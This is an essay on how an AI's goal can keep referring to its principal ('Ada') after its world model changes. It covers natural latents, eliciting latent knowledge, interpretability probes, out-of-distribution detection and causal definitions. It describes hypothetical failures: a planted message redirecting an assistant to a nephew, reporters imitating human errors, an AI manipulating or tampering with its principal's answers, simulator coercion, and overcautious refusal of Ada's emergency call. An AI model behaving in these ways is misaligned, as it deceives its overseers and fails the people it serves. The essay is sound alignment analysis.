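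*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that two agents can have very different natural latents even when their predictions differ only slightly. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback-Leibler divergence. But the natural latent for the first agent is the whole million-bit message, while for the second it is empty, and both are natural to within about a billionth of a bit.

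Some readers thought concepts should behave this way. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up the brain, so there is no reason to expect a little evidence to change an ontology only slightly. Another doubted that a realistic agent would blend two incompatible theories into one concept, when it could keep separate concepts for each and then work out which theory was right.

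Both replies are reasonable defences of natural latents, but they are less helpful to someone who has defined a goal in terms of one. Suppose the assistant's concept of its user depends on the theory that the person on the phone and the person at the laptop are always the same. Evidence that they are unrelated should make it drop that concept, and its goal would then no longer refer to anything. If the assistant kept both theories in mind, it could at least notice that this was about to happen.

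The article also describes a partial repair, which builds the latent by redrawing each observation at random given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent would imply about the message. A more general bound, which the article calls mediocre, grows with the number of observations. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when the new model predicts better than when the predictions stay the same.

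### A guaranteed translation may still be hard to find

The guarantee is that the new model contains enough information to determine who Ada is, not that it contains an element for her. A model that kept only raw video of her would meet the conditions, because anyone able to recognise her could identify her from the video. In a model that contains only fields, the pattern that corresponds to Ada could be as hard to use as an encrypted file, which determines its contents but doesn't help someone without the key.

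The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the bolder claim that many different minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. If it is true of persons, a new model would probably have a usable concept of Ada as well as information about her. Wentworth and Lorell support it with two arguments from their theorems. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the dependence between observations, so a mind with limited memory has reason to store it. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from every observation, so a mind that can't rely on any particular observation has reason to track it. They also point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already picked out most of the things that words could refer to. Different neural networks also seem to converge on similar internal representations.

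These reasons to expect convergence don't prove it, but persons look like a favourable case, since children quickly learn who "Grandma" is. The hypothesis is less reassuring about copies, or about Ada after a severe stroke, because humans have no settled concept in those cases for an AI to converge on.

Even if the concept is present, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still face the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents. The proof suggests a way to start. Engineers could take a state of the new model, use the model to generate a sighting that the state would produce, and run the old method of recognising Ada on that sighting. If the conditions hold, almost every sighting generated from the same state will give the same answer, and that answer is the translation. This only works if the new model can still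 generate pictures and sounds and the engineers have kept the old recogniser. It also carries the recogniser's mistakes into the new model, such as accepting a good recording of Ada as Ada.

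## What does an AI trained on a person's judgements learn to refer to?

De Blanc, Armstrong, and Wentworth and Lorell all start from a concept that someone can already identify in the AI's first model. But developers of large neural networks can't reliably find the part of the network that stands for Ada, so they collect her judgements and adjust the network until its outputs match them. Training, rather than the developers, then determines the pointer, which may pick out Ada or anything else that matched her judgements equally well.

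### The philosopher and the quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he expects to hold and thinks Yudkowsky rejects. If the hypothesis failed so badly that a faithful translation of a human concept was too long to fit inside an AI, he wrote, the AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they meant. If its goal was to keep humans around, that goal would be about its own concept of "humans", and it might replace people with something that fitted this concept but needed fewer resources. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

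A reader asked how an AI could deal with people without understanding their concepts. Wentworth answered by describing a hypothetical AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its simulations contain people, because people are patterns in the fields, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. The reader objected that physicists can still solve mechanics problems without relativity, so a brilliant AI could switch to human concepts whenever it needed them. Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth replied that it might never need them. For example, it could pass an exam by predicting which answers would cause the physical system we call an examiner to give full marks.

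The commenter dxu applied this to training in an exchange with Ebenezer Dukakis (*All of Ebenezer Dukakis's Comments + Replies*). Suppose developers want an AI to give a certain philosopher's verdicts on moral questions. They can't point to the philosopher inside a model made of fields, so they reward the AI whenever its answer matches what the philosopher said. The AI may learn to work out what the philosopher believes. But it may instead learn to predict the sound waves in the air where the philosopher was sitting, or the contents of the computer memory that stored the philosopher's works.

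During training these come to the same thing. If $D$ is the set of training questions, $y(x)$ the philosopher's verdict on question $x$, and $f(x)$ the AI's answer, training looks for a rule $f$ with a low total error

$$L(f) = \sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(f(x),\, y(x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far an answer is from the verdict. A rule that tracks the philosopher, a rule that tracks the air and a rule that tracks the memory all match $y$ on every question in $D$, so they all have the same $L$. Which one the AI ends up with depends on the design of the network and the training procedure. Then the philosopher goes home and someone reuses the computer. The air and the memory still exist, and an AI that learned to track either of them will go on doing so, although neither contains any moral philosophy now.

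The AI has to predict what the philosopher *would* have said about a question that nobody asks the philosopher. There is therefore never a real answer to check the prediction against, as there is with an ordinary forecast once the outcome is known.

### Would a real AI make this mistake?

Dukakis doubted this, expecting training on English text to produce a solid translation between the AI's internal model and English. An AI that predicts the next word of a book by simulating its author has to work out the author's words from the simulation, and it would practise this on an enormous number of authors. Dukakis also expected a preference for simplicity to push the model itself towards an English speaker's categories. dxu replied that getting the words right doesn't show where the AI reads them from, since a computer's memory contains the words too.

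Variety in the training data settles part of this dispute. A region of air can match one philosopher in one room, but thousands of authors from different centuries have no room in common. Dukakis made a similar point about computers, arguing that separate documents give an AI little reason to learn which server holds each of them. Variety doesn't rule out less exotic candidates, however. All the training data was written by one person and kept by another, so "what the author believed" and "what the author was willing to publish" still fit it almost equally well. Similarly, an assistant that learns from Ada's approvals is unlikely to track the air in her kitchen, but it could easily track whatever makes her press "approve".

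Dukakis also pointed out that developers test their models on data they have held back. dxu answered that this data usually comes from the same source as the rest, so it contains the same accidental correlations. A random test could easily miss something as rare as an impersonation of Ada. Developers do much better by creating the test situations themselves. One session with the philosopher in a different room would rule out the air as a candidate, and one with the computer switched off would rule out its memory. But they can only test for candidates they have thought of.

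Dukakis also replied that someone could always be present, so that the AI always has an actual person to predict. dxu thought this unrealistic for a product like ChatGPT, where a person would have to check every output before it reached the user. It is more realistic for an assistant with one principal. Ada is often at home, and developers could also ask her a week later what she thinks of decisions the assistant made without her. That would supply the missing verdicts in every case she is able to judge, but not for plans too complicated for her to follow. Her presence also ties the assistant to her reactions, which a clever enough assistant could manipulate.

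Both sides agreed that an AI could not compute the world as quantum fields. dxu used the example as a worst case and accepted that a more plausible AI might well learn the philosopher's actual beliefs. Dukakis thought the problem would appear very late, if ever, and would then cause random failures that people could easily spot. That is probably true of an AI that reads philosophy from an empty room. But an assistant that has learned to serve whoever holds Ada's account will behave sensibly and politely towards a thief, so its failure won't look random.

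One commenter under Wentworth's post doubted that there is always a right answer for the AI to learn. We can describe a thermostat as wanting a certain temperature, but nothing in it determines whether it wants its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at that temperature. A superintelligent AI might see people the same way, and would have to interpret them as well as observe them. This worry applies more to what Ada wants than to who she is. Some of her wishes may be indeterminate, but on an ordinary day it is a fact that the woman in the kitchen is Ada and not Bea.

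### Having the concept and aiming at it

Yudkowsky replied under the post that he expects an AI's concepts to resemble human ones in some areas, and wouldn't be surprised to find that it has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying. An AI that doesn't experience effort might have no such concept. He regards human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective.

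When another commenter asked for examples, the answer listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. "Ada" seems to belong with them, because observers with very different minds could agree about which body is hers and where it went yesterday. "What Ada would find acceptable" is closer to "easy to understand". Wentworth, replying to Yudkowsky a year and a half later, thought an AI might well have the human concept of "easy to understand" for predicting humans, but would not use it in its own thinking the way a human does.

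Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can robustly aim the AI at the intended concept, or at anything else its builders choose, even if the AI contains a reasonably short translation of that concept. He guessed that this separate doubt accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth shared the doubt, and said that his own hopes mostly don't rely on training to aim the AI.

So an assistant could have an excellent concept of Ada but a goal about something else. A commenter argued that any AI that predicts people well will probably represent their values, including those they are trying and failing to put into words, much as knowing the correct answer helps someone predict students' mistakes. But the commenter saw little reason for the AI's own goals to be related to those representations. The representations would mainly be useful to researchers, who might find them in the network and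 then connect a goal to them by some other method.

A former colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remembered him as once being more optimistic about ontology identification than the colleague was. Yudkowsky had apparently expected people to solve it while making AI more capable, because an idea like carbon atoms in diamond is stable, and "you don't forget how to ride a bike". That stability is a reason to expect the AI to keep the concept, but it isn't evidence that training attached the goal to that concept in the first place.

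### When the concept is vague at the time of aiming

The *pointer resolution problem* is that an AI's goal may point to a crude concept. A network learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. If it later learns several related and more precise concepts, the original pointer may fit more than one of them. An 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat has a similar problem. The altruist cares about something real, perhaps whether animals can suffer, but has only a crude concept for it. A plain yes or no would be misleading, and so would a lecture on why "soul" is the wrong word.

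Suppose the assistant's early training requires only a rough concept of "the user". As it improves, it learns to distinguish the person typing, the account owner, the person who pays for the service and the person whose interests are at stake. Ada may be all four. But if she uses her elderly father's account to write a letter for him, and her employer pays for the service, the rough concept no longer determines whom the assistant should serve. This is Armstrong's splintering, occurring within a network during training. Timing also matters, because a goal attached early may inherit all the vagueness of the early concept.

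An AI that keeps learning after its release could run into this at any time. A commenter on *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gave the example of an AI that comes to believe that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds as well. If its goal is to serve humans, it would then serve those minds too, even though nobody had changed the goal.

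One reader thought the problem was largely solved for language models. They learn from trillions of words of human writing, and much of that task is working out what people mean. Developers can therefore point to a concept by describing it, and the model will understand what they mean even if the concept is confused, as it does with vampires and unicorns. This seems right about comprehension. A language model would handle the question about animal souls better than most people. But the reader admitted that pointing by description is fragile, because other text in the conversation can change how the model behaves. For example, a message claiming "Ada has asked her nephew to take over" also describes whom to serve, so it could lead Ada's assistant to serve her nephew instead.

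### Translating the AI's knowledge or imitating a person

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center posed a closely related problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. Its internal model may contain the information that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Developers want to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the AI's internal model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

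Developers can train a reporter to answer questions about what an AI knows, but they can only train it on questions that people can answer. A reporter that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms would answer these correctly, and so would one that predicts what a person watching the vault's cameras would say. The two reporters disagree when the cameras show a diamond that is no longer in the vault, and in that case the person can't tell which one is right.

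The translator uses "diamond" to refer to the diamond itself, while the imitator uses it to refer to what an observer would believe about the diamond. In Ada's house, the question might be "Did Ada ask for this payment?" A translator would say no if the assistant's model contained the information that the voice was a clone, while an imitator would say yes if the recording would have convinced the developers.

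A preference for simple reporters may favour the imitator. Let $K$ be the length of a reporter's program, and suppose that training minimizes the number of wrong answers plus $\lambda K$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of length. The translator has to connect human concepts to the AI's, so it gets longer as the AI's model becomes larger and stranger. The imitator needs a model of how people interpret camera images, which need not grow in the same way. The imitator may therefore eventually become shorter than the translator.

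Mistakes in the training answers have a similar effect. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions and a trick fools them in 20. Training marks the translator wrong on those 20 because it gives the true answers, but marks the imitator right because it repeats the mistakes. The imitator therefore scores better, even though it refers to the wrong thing. For Ada's assistant, a few carefully checked answers about impersonations could therefore be more useful than thousands of careless ones.

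### Could an AI extend the answers by itself?

One response to Christiano and his colleagues' request for feedback tried to show that a full solution would be suspiciously powerful. The argument concerns *automated ontology identification*, defined by two guarantees. Let $T$ be the cases where the true answer to a question is yes, and $E$ the easy cases that people can answer. The method must use training answers in $E$ to produce a reporter that outputs yes only for cases in $T$, and outputs yes for at least one case outside $E$. The reporter may output no when the true answer is yes.

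The method can then train on its own results. If $B_n$ is the set of cases where the $n$th reporter says yes, all those answers are correct, so developers can add them to the easy cases:

$$E_{n+1} = E_n \cup B_n$$

They train a new reporter on the larger set, and repeat. Each new reporter must answer yes to a new case. If the number of cases is finite and every round succeeds, the process ends only when it has found every case whose true answer is yes, so the answer to any remaining case must be no. A method that generalizes by a single case would therefore answer them all. With infinitely many cases, the steps could shrink and the process might never find every yes. They did not prove that it would, and they were looking for an impossibility result but had not found one.

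They find the conclusion implausible because some of those cases depend on what people value. If a robot surgeon turned someone's pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would do no harm. A method that correctly extends "healthy" and "the diamond is in the vault" to these cases must have some information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. The training answers were purely factual, which raises the earlier puzzle of where that information could have come from.

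One critic suggested that the reporter could say "ambiguous" in strange cases, and that an AI could choose plans whose results are clear. Another pointed out that the argument assumes success for every larger set of easy cases, including sets where the question has lost its meaning, so anyone who doubts that assumption need not accept the conclusion. A third expected the process to stop by itself once it had covered everything that follows from the training answers under fairly weak assumptions. The proposers had anticipated part of this, and argued that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of human values.

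The critics seem to be right about most of what an assistant does. In many cases the meaning of "Ada is at home" is clear even though nobody can check whether it's true, and a reporter that handled only those cases would be very useful. Choosing plans with clear results helps less with a person than with a diamond, because the assistant doesn't choose whether Ada has a stroke.

The repetition is also risky, because it relies on a guarantee that must hold in every round. If each round had a 1% chance of producing a false yes, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be about 37%, and each false yes would become a training answer for later rounds.

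### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Much of this debate depends on how alien an AI's concepts will be, which researchers can partly measure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggested that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

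Their main measurement used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers listed the ten other items that each network represented most similarly, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of these neighbours. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 16%.

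That is well above chance but far from a common ontology. The measure is also coarse for finding a person. Two networks could agree perfectly that a photo of Ada resembles other photos of women in kitchens, even if neither could distinguish her from Bea. They could also agree that a recording of Ada resembles Ada, and both would then mistake the recording for her.

Researchers can also test whether representations are interchangeable by *model stitching*, which means connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checking whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies neighbour overlap and stitching to models that predict the results of actions, the kind that matters most for an assistant that plans. It notes that earlier research on the hypothesis had largely left such models out.

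*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenged the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), this work suggests that some of the measured similarity comes from chance correlations, more of which are possible in larger networks.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises an objection that would apply even if the agreement were perfect. Suppose a mental state occurs whenever someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. The state could refer to horses, so that the response to the cow is a mistake, or to horses-or-cows-in-the-dark, so that there is no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Correlation alone can't solve it, and neither can a second network with the same correlations. An internal state that responds to Ada and to good clones of her voice could likewise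 mean "Ada", with occasional errors, or "Ada or a good clone". The article recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. For the assistant, that might mean checking whether it withdraws a payment after discovering that the voice was a clone.

Almost all these networks also learned from text and photographs that people made and chose to put online. They may agree because they have all absorbed human categories, not because every capable mind would arrive at them, so their agreement is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is more reassuring for developers whose assistant is a language model, since the model will contain the human concept of a person whatever the reason. An AI that learned mainly from its own sensors and experiments would be a fairer test of the hypothesis, but relying on the hypothesis would be more dangerous with such an AI.

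### Looking for the user inside a language model

Developers would need to find an internal concept before they could tie a goal to it. A common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a city or a kind of programming error. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

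The language model was the same each time, so this *feature splitting* came from the tool. A developer who found a single feature for Ada would have to ask whether a larger dictionary would divide it into Ada at work, Ada on the phone and Ada as her relatives describe her. David Chanin and colleagues found a worse form of the problem the same year. A feature that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" failed to respond to some words that do, such as "short", because a more specific feature for the word responded instead. A feature for Ada could likewise fail in the situations that have their own feature, perhaps "Ada in hospital".

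Language models do represent the person they are talking to. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained simple *probes*, which read information from a network's internal activity, on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. The probes could estimate the user's age, gender, education and social class from the conversation. When the researchers changed these estimates inside the model, its answers changed too, so the model was using them. But many people fit the same profile. If Bea is the same age as Ada and went to the same school, the assistant can't tell from the profile that Bea has taken over the keyboard.

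Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can separate what a model knows from what a particular person would say. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. Probes trained on Alice's questions could usually recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity on Bob's. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging for efforts to build an AI that reports what it knows instead of imitating a person's answers. However, the researchers knew all the correct answers and had added Bob's errors to models that already had the knowledge. Knowledge and imitation may be harder to separate in an AI that has learned to satisfy its users from the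 start.

Some evidence suggests that internal mechanisms survive further training. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box, and compared it with versions that had received more training, including some trained on arithmetic. Largely the same parts of the network performed the task in all of them, and the extra training made those parts better at it. An assistant's way of keeping track of who is who might be just as durable under ordinary updates. However, the models in this study were small, and the extra training was light compared with the original training. The finding also concerns a skill rather than a goal, and a network could remain excellent at telling Ada from Bea while further training moved its goal from Ada to whoever gives the reward.

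## Can the AI find the person again by asking, by tracing causes or by repeating the search?

If an AI's goal no longer refers to its principal after a change of model, the AI could try to find her again by asking somebody, looking for whoever caused the data it learned from, or repeating the search that found her in the old model. Designers could also define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the AI believes about the world.

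### Asking the programmers

Suppose Ada's assistant can't tell whether the unconscious patient or the program answering her messages counts as Ada. Arbital recommends that an AI in this position ask its programmers. It could instead give each candidate some weight, as if it were merely unsure which one was right. Asking matters most when the candidates call for different actions. If Ada would want the heating bill paid whether she is the patient or the program, the assistant can pay it first and ask later.

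Yudkowsky objects that "ask the programmers" also contains a pointer, since the AI has to find the programmers in its current model. If that model contains only quantum fields where the old one had people made of atoms, the AI may not know whom to ask. A backup reference doesn't help much, because Ada and the developers are all people, and an AI whose model has no people loses track of all of them at once.

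The commenter who blamed the whole problem on the toy example of diamond thought that an AI could likewise relearn what a programmer is or, more probably, that its beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust by themselves as its beliefs about physics change. This seems right about knowledge, since a language model that learned new physics would still know which company built it. But the AI also has to use that knowledge when it follows the instruction to ask, and relearning may repeat an old mistake. If the AI learned "programmer" from messages sent through an administrator's account, it may conclude again that a programmer is anyone who uses that account.

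### Asking before the change

The AI can avoid the circle by asking while its old model still recognises the person. For example, before the developers install an update, the current version can show Ada example situations that the new version would treat as her giving an instruction. The developers then install the update only if she agrees.

Arbital counts ontology identification among the problems that developers are more likely to avert in AIs that only carry out assigned tasks. The problem might be solvable in practice if programmers can read through changes to the AI's model fast enough, or if routine changes leave some levels of the model intact.

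So the reply answers the circularity objection, but only under several conditions. There has to be a distinct moment before the change, whereas ordinary training shifts a network's internal code a little at every step. Developers would need to keep a working copy of the old version and have it ask the questions. Ada also has to understand what she is being asked. She can't say which pattern of field values is her, so the examples have to be pictures, sounds or descriptions. Finally, the old version has to be right about whom it serves, because if it already serves whoever holds the account, a thief who takes over the account can approve the update.

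Developers could instead reserve a channel for answers, such as a particular phone line to their office. If the AI's instructions define an answer as whatever arrives on that line, anyone who gains control of the line can answer, including the AI. If the instructions define an answer more generally, so that the developers can replace the line, the AI again has to work out what counts as reaching the developers.

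An assistant has less reason to tamper with the answer if it is only trying to find out who Ada is, because a fake answer wouldn't help it do that. If it already favours one candidate, it might gain from tampering. Arbital therefore lists, among the results researchers still need, an analysis showing that an agent has no motive to make the world identify its goal in a particular way.

### Asking only when the goal splinters

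Human answers are slow and expensive, so an AI needs to know when to ask. Armstrong proposes that it ask when its goal splinters, meaning that a better model leaves the goal without a single natural successor. If it can't get an answer, it should act more cautiously the more badly the goal has splintered. He contrasts this with designs with a fixed level of caution, which give the AI no way to judge when caution is useful. One reader found the idea natural because we would want a human assistant to ask for help when surprised by what they saw or torn about what to do.

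In the most cautious version, the AI judges each action by whichever surviving goal gives it the lowest score. For example, the body-only version of the goal about Ada gives 0 to obeying a thief with a cloned voice and a stolen login, so the assistant refuses. But it also gives 0 to obeying Ada when she calls from a friend's phone, so the assistant refuses her too, which is unsafe if she is calling because she needs an ambulance.

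Armstrong also distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed from preferences that are undefined. Ada can say whether a phone call was hers. But if the assistant asks which of two exact copies of her it should serve, she may have no opinion, and asking more often won't give her one.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that asking can make learning safe under certain assumptions. Suppose an agent must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it can learn only by trying them, it can't be sure of choosing well. The agent in the paper can also ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current situation. It asks when the situation is too far from anything it has seen, by some measure of distance, and otherwise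 relies on what it has learned. Over a long enough period, its average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and $T$ the number of decisions, the bound on the total shortfall compared with the mentor grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

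$T$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{2n+2}$ to halve the average shortfall that this bound allows. The factor is 1,024 if four numbers describe each situation, perhaps one for each of Ada's features, and about 4 million if ten do. The agent may do much better than the bound in practice.

The assumptions are a bigger obstacle for Ada. The proof takes as given a measure of distance between situations and assumes that advice carries over between nearby ones. A good clone of Ada's voice is very close to her real voice by any measure based on sound, yet the assistant should respond to the two in opposite ways. Replacing the world model would also require a new measure. Plaut and colleagues also compare the agent with its mentor, so if a thief answers the questions, the theorem guarantees that the assistant will eventually serve the thief about as well as the thief could.

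### No detector catches every case

Another reader told Armstrong that machine learning already has many ways to measure uncertainty. These prevent many kinds of failures, the reader said, but shouldn't be expected to catch every bad situation. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree and only one part of handling such situations.

Experiments support the reader. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied methods that use a trained classifier to flag inputs unlike its training data. They trained one network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a standard method scored 0.537 at flagging dogs as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network hadn't learned them. Similarly, an assistant that has learned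 to tell Ada from her husband and children may not notice anything odd when her twin Bea sits down at the desk.

In larger networks, the useful features were sometimes present but hard to pick out. Keeping only the most relevant features improved the standard method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but which ones to keep depended on the kind of unfamiliar picture. In Ada's case, the AI might detect Bea from her walk, but a cloned voice only from faint flaws in the sound, so developers would have to know what kind of impostor to expect. Li and colleagues also found that bigger models, more data and training on unfamiliar examples did not remove the underlying problem.

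Some of the reported failures are less fundamental. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had put a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar examples. Correcting this raised a score from 0.326 to 0.911. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) confirms that perfect detection is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, but gives a method that works if a minimum distance separates them. No fixed number of examples is enough for every such problem, however. A stranger's face is probably far enough from Ada's for the method to work, but an assistant that can only listen could not distinguish Ada from a perfect recording of her.

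### Who caused the data?

A goal can also refer to a person through what she caused. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI a strawberry and wants it to learn about something that caused the image, not about the pattern of pixels. For Ada, the designers might define the principal as "the person who caused the messages in the first month's log". Unlike a list of facts about her face, genome or character, this definition can distinguish Ada from an exact copy who already existed that month, because only one of them typed the messages. If someone made the copy later, both women remember typing them, and the definition doesn't settle which one is the principal.

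Tracing causes is difficult because a message has many of them. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* follows a training label back through its history. A strawberry grows on a farm, one person puts it on a pedestal, and another sees it, decides it is a strawberry and presses a button. The designers mean the strawberry, but the AI could learn about any link in the chain. The log of Ada's messages has a similar history. Perhaps her employer asked her to write, she decided what to say, her fingers moved, the keyboard sent a signal and the account accepted the text. "The cause of the messages" fits all of these. "The person who caused them" is better, but it still includes the employer, and the AI needs a concept of a person to apply it.

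More training data alone won't make the AI pick the right link. Like the reporter that imitates people, a concept further down the chain predicts the labeller's mistakes, such as pressing the button for a scarf after slipping on a banana peel. An AI may also switch to a different link after its training. At first it might understand strawberries but not the psychology of the person labelling them. Once it understands both, "whatever makes that person press the button" predicts the labels more accurately.

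Experiments by the AI can make this worse. Suppose the AI wonders whether "Ada" means a particular woman or whoever controls the account. It tests this by sending itself an instruction from the account. The log records a valid instruction, which seems to confirm that "Ada" means whoever controls the account. Arbital therefore suggests that the AI describe the possible meanings to its users and ask which they intended, without trying out real examples.

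It also suggests limiting what the concept can contain. A learning algorithm could keep what it infers about the labeller and what it infers about strawberries in separate parts of the model, or stop the concept of a strawberry from growing more complicated once it is good enough. Developers could try this with current methods on small problems. A very capable AI might still get around these limits by finding some complicated property of the object that amounts to a model of the labeller.

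### Who caused the AI?

Designers could trace the AI's own history instead of its data. Arbital suggests that the AI might be able to identify its programmers as the agents that caused its code. This causal description might still work after the AI's world model is replaced. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a theory of agents whose hypotheses can each have a different ontology of physical states. Given such a hypothesis, the theory determines roughly which computations the physical universe is running. If people's minds correspond to such computations, an AI could look for them whether its hypothesis describes the world as atoms or as fields.

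Kosoy has proposed finding the user on this basis. The AI first looks for agents that could have prevented its code from running. Among these, it picks the one with which it has the fastest two-way connection, meaning that each one's actions quickly affect what the other observes. Someone reading the screen and typing replies would have a fast connection of this kind. Requiring that the agent could have prevented the code from running stops the AI from building a new agent, putting it at the keyboard and treating it as the user.

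This would exclude a thief who first encountered the assistant years later. But it fits a custom-built AI better than a commercial product. If a million households use the same assistant, no single customer could have prevented its code from running, so the definition would have to refer to the copy in Ada's house. It could then pick Bea if she helped set up the assistant and was sitting closer to it. Kosoy also acknowledges that the proposal needs a classifier to tell humans from other agents, but has no concrete plan for building one. Once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it will defer to its users only as far as the goal it has inferred requires, so Ada may not be able to correct it if it has picked the wrong person.

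### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano pointed out a stranger way for causal definitions to fail. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of an AI and give each one the same data as the real AI. If there were a million simulated copies and one real AI, and the AI considered itself equally likely to be any of them, it would put the chance that it was real at about one in a million. It would then conclude that the simulator was the most probable cause of its data. An assistant told to serve whoever caused the messages in its log would decide that this meant the simulator instead of Ada.

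Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* gives three conditions for this attack. The AI has to reason about what causes its observations. It has to expect that there are distant superintelligences that care about what happens here and that choose as though their choices determined what the AI predicts about them. And its goal has to depend on its beliefs about its environment. A simulator would use some computing power and gain control over everything the AI could later reach. The harm would come from the AI's own beliefs, so a simulator would prefer not to run the simulations, as long as the AI still expected it to.

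Christiano didn't want the problem named after him, said that others had seen it earlier, and thought researchers should work on less exotic failures first. He also doubted that the attack would work on a well-designed AI. An AI that expected simulators to interfere would keep making wrong predictions, and by the hundredth mistake it should learn that it isn't in a simulation. In his view, an AI that gives equal weight to every possible observer has failed at learning. The reply was that simulating a young AI takes very little computation, so the superintelligence might really do it. The AI's belief would then not be an error, and a safeguard that only removes false beliefs wouldn't help.

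Researchers also disagree about Christiano's related argument that agents inside some of the programs AIXI considers could manipulate its predictions. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic describes being partly persuaded by it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that nothing inside a program could run AIXI's method of prediction exactly, because no computer can. That objection doesn't apply to Ada's assistant, which runs on ordinary computers and could be simulated.

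Arbital recommends keeping limited AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano considered this futile for sophisticated systems, since humans can imagine these scenarios. The threat seems remote for a household assistant, but a more ordinary version seems realistic. Developers can test assistants in simulated households, and an assistant that knows this might reasonably conclude that a test script caused its messages.

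### Repeating the search

Designers could write a program that finds an object by its structure, as in Arbital's search for diamond by its bonds, and run it again whenever the AI's model changes. For Ada, the program might look for something that moves continuously through the house, has a certain size and shape, and produces her voice. Unlike asking, this doesn't require anyone to be available, but the program must be able to read the model's format.

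*Half-baked idea* tries to relax this requirement. The AI gets a list of properties that objects have in its camera images, such as continuous movement and typical speeds and sizes, and searches for a world model that contains objects with those properties. The AI might settle on the moving shapes on the camera's screen. To prevent this, the proposal favours the model with the most such objects, since the world contains far more animals, for example, than any camera shows. The model's complexity must also be limited, or the AI could invent any number of objects.

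One commenter objected that the properties might also fit atoms, quantum fields or single cells. Even a search for something with wants and beliefs could find atoms, because an atom can be described as "wanting" to obey the laws of physics and "believing" whatever its surroundings are like. The proposer answered that the method was only meant to find physical objects, not minds. But a goal about what Ada wants also requires finding her wants. A search that prefers models with more Adas also works against a goal about one person, because it would favour a model that counts her recordings and lookalikes as Adas.

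People, rather than a program, can repeat the search. They would inspect the model after each change and mark the part that stands for Ada. People can notice problems that no programmer planned for, but they are slow. If an update affected a million households and each took ten minutes to check, the inspection would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 80 people. Developers would probably check only a sample, which might not include Ada's household.

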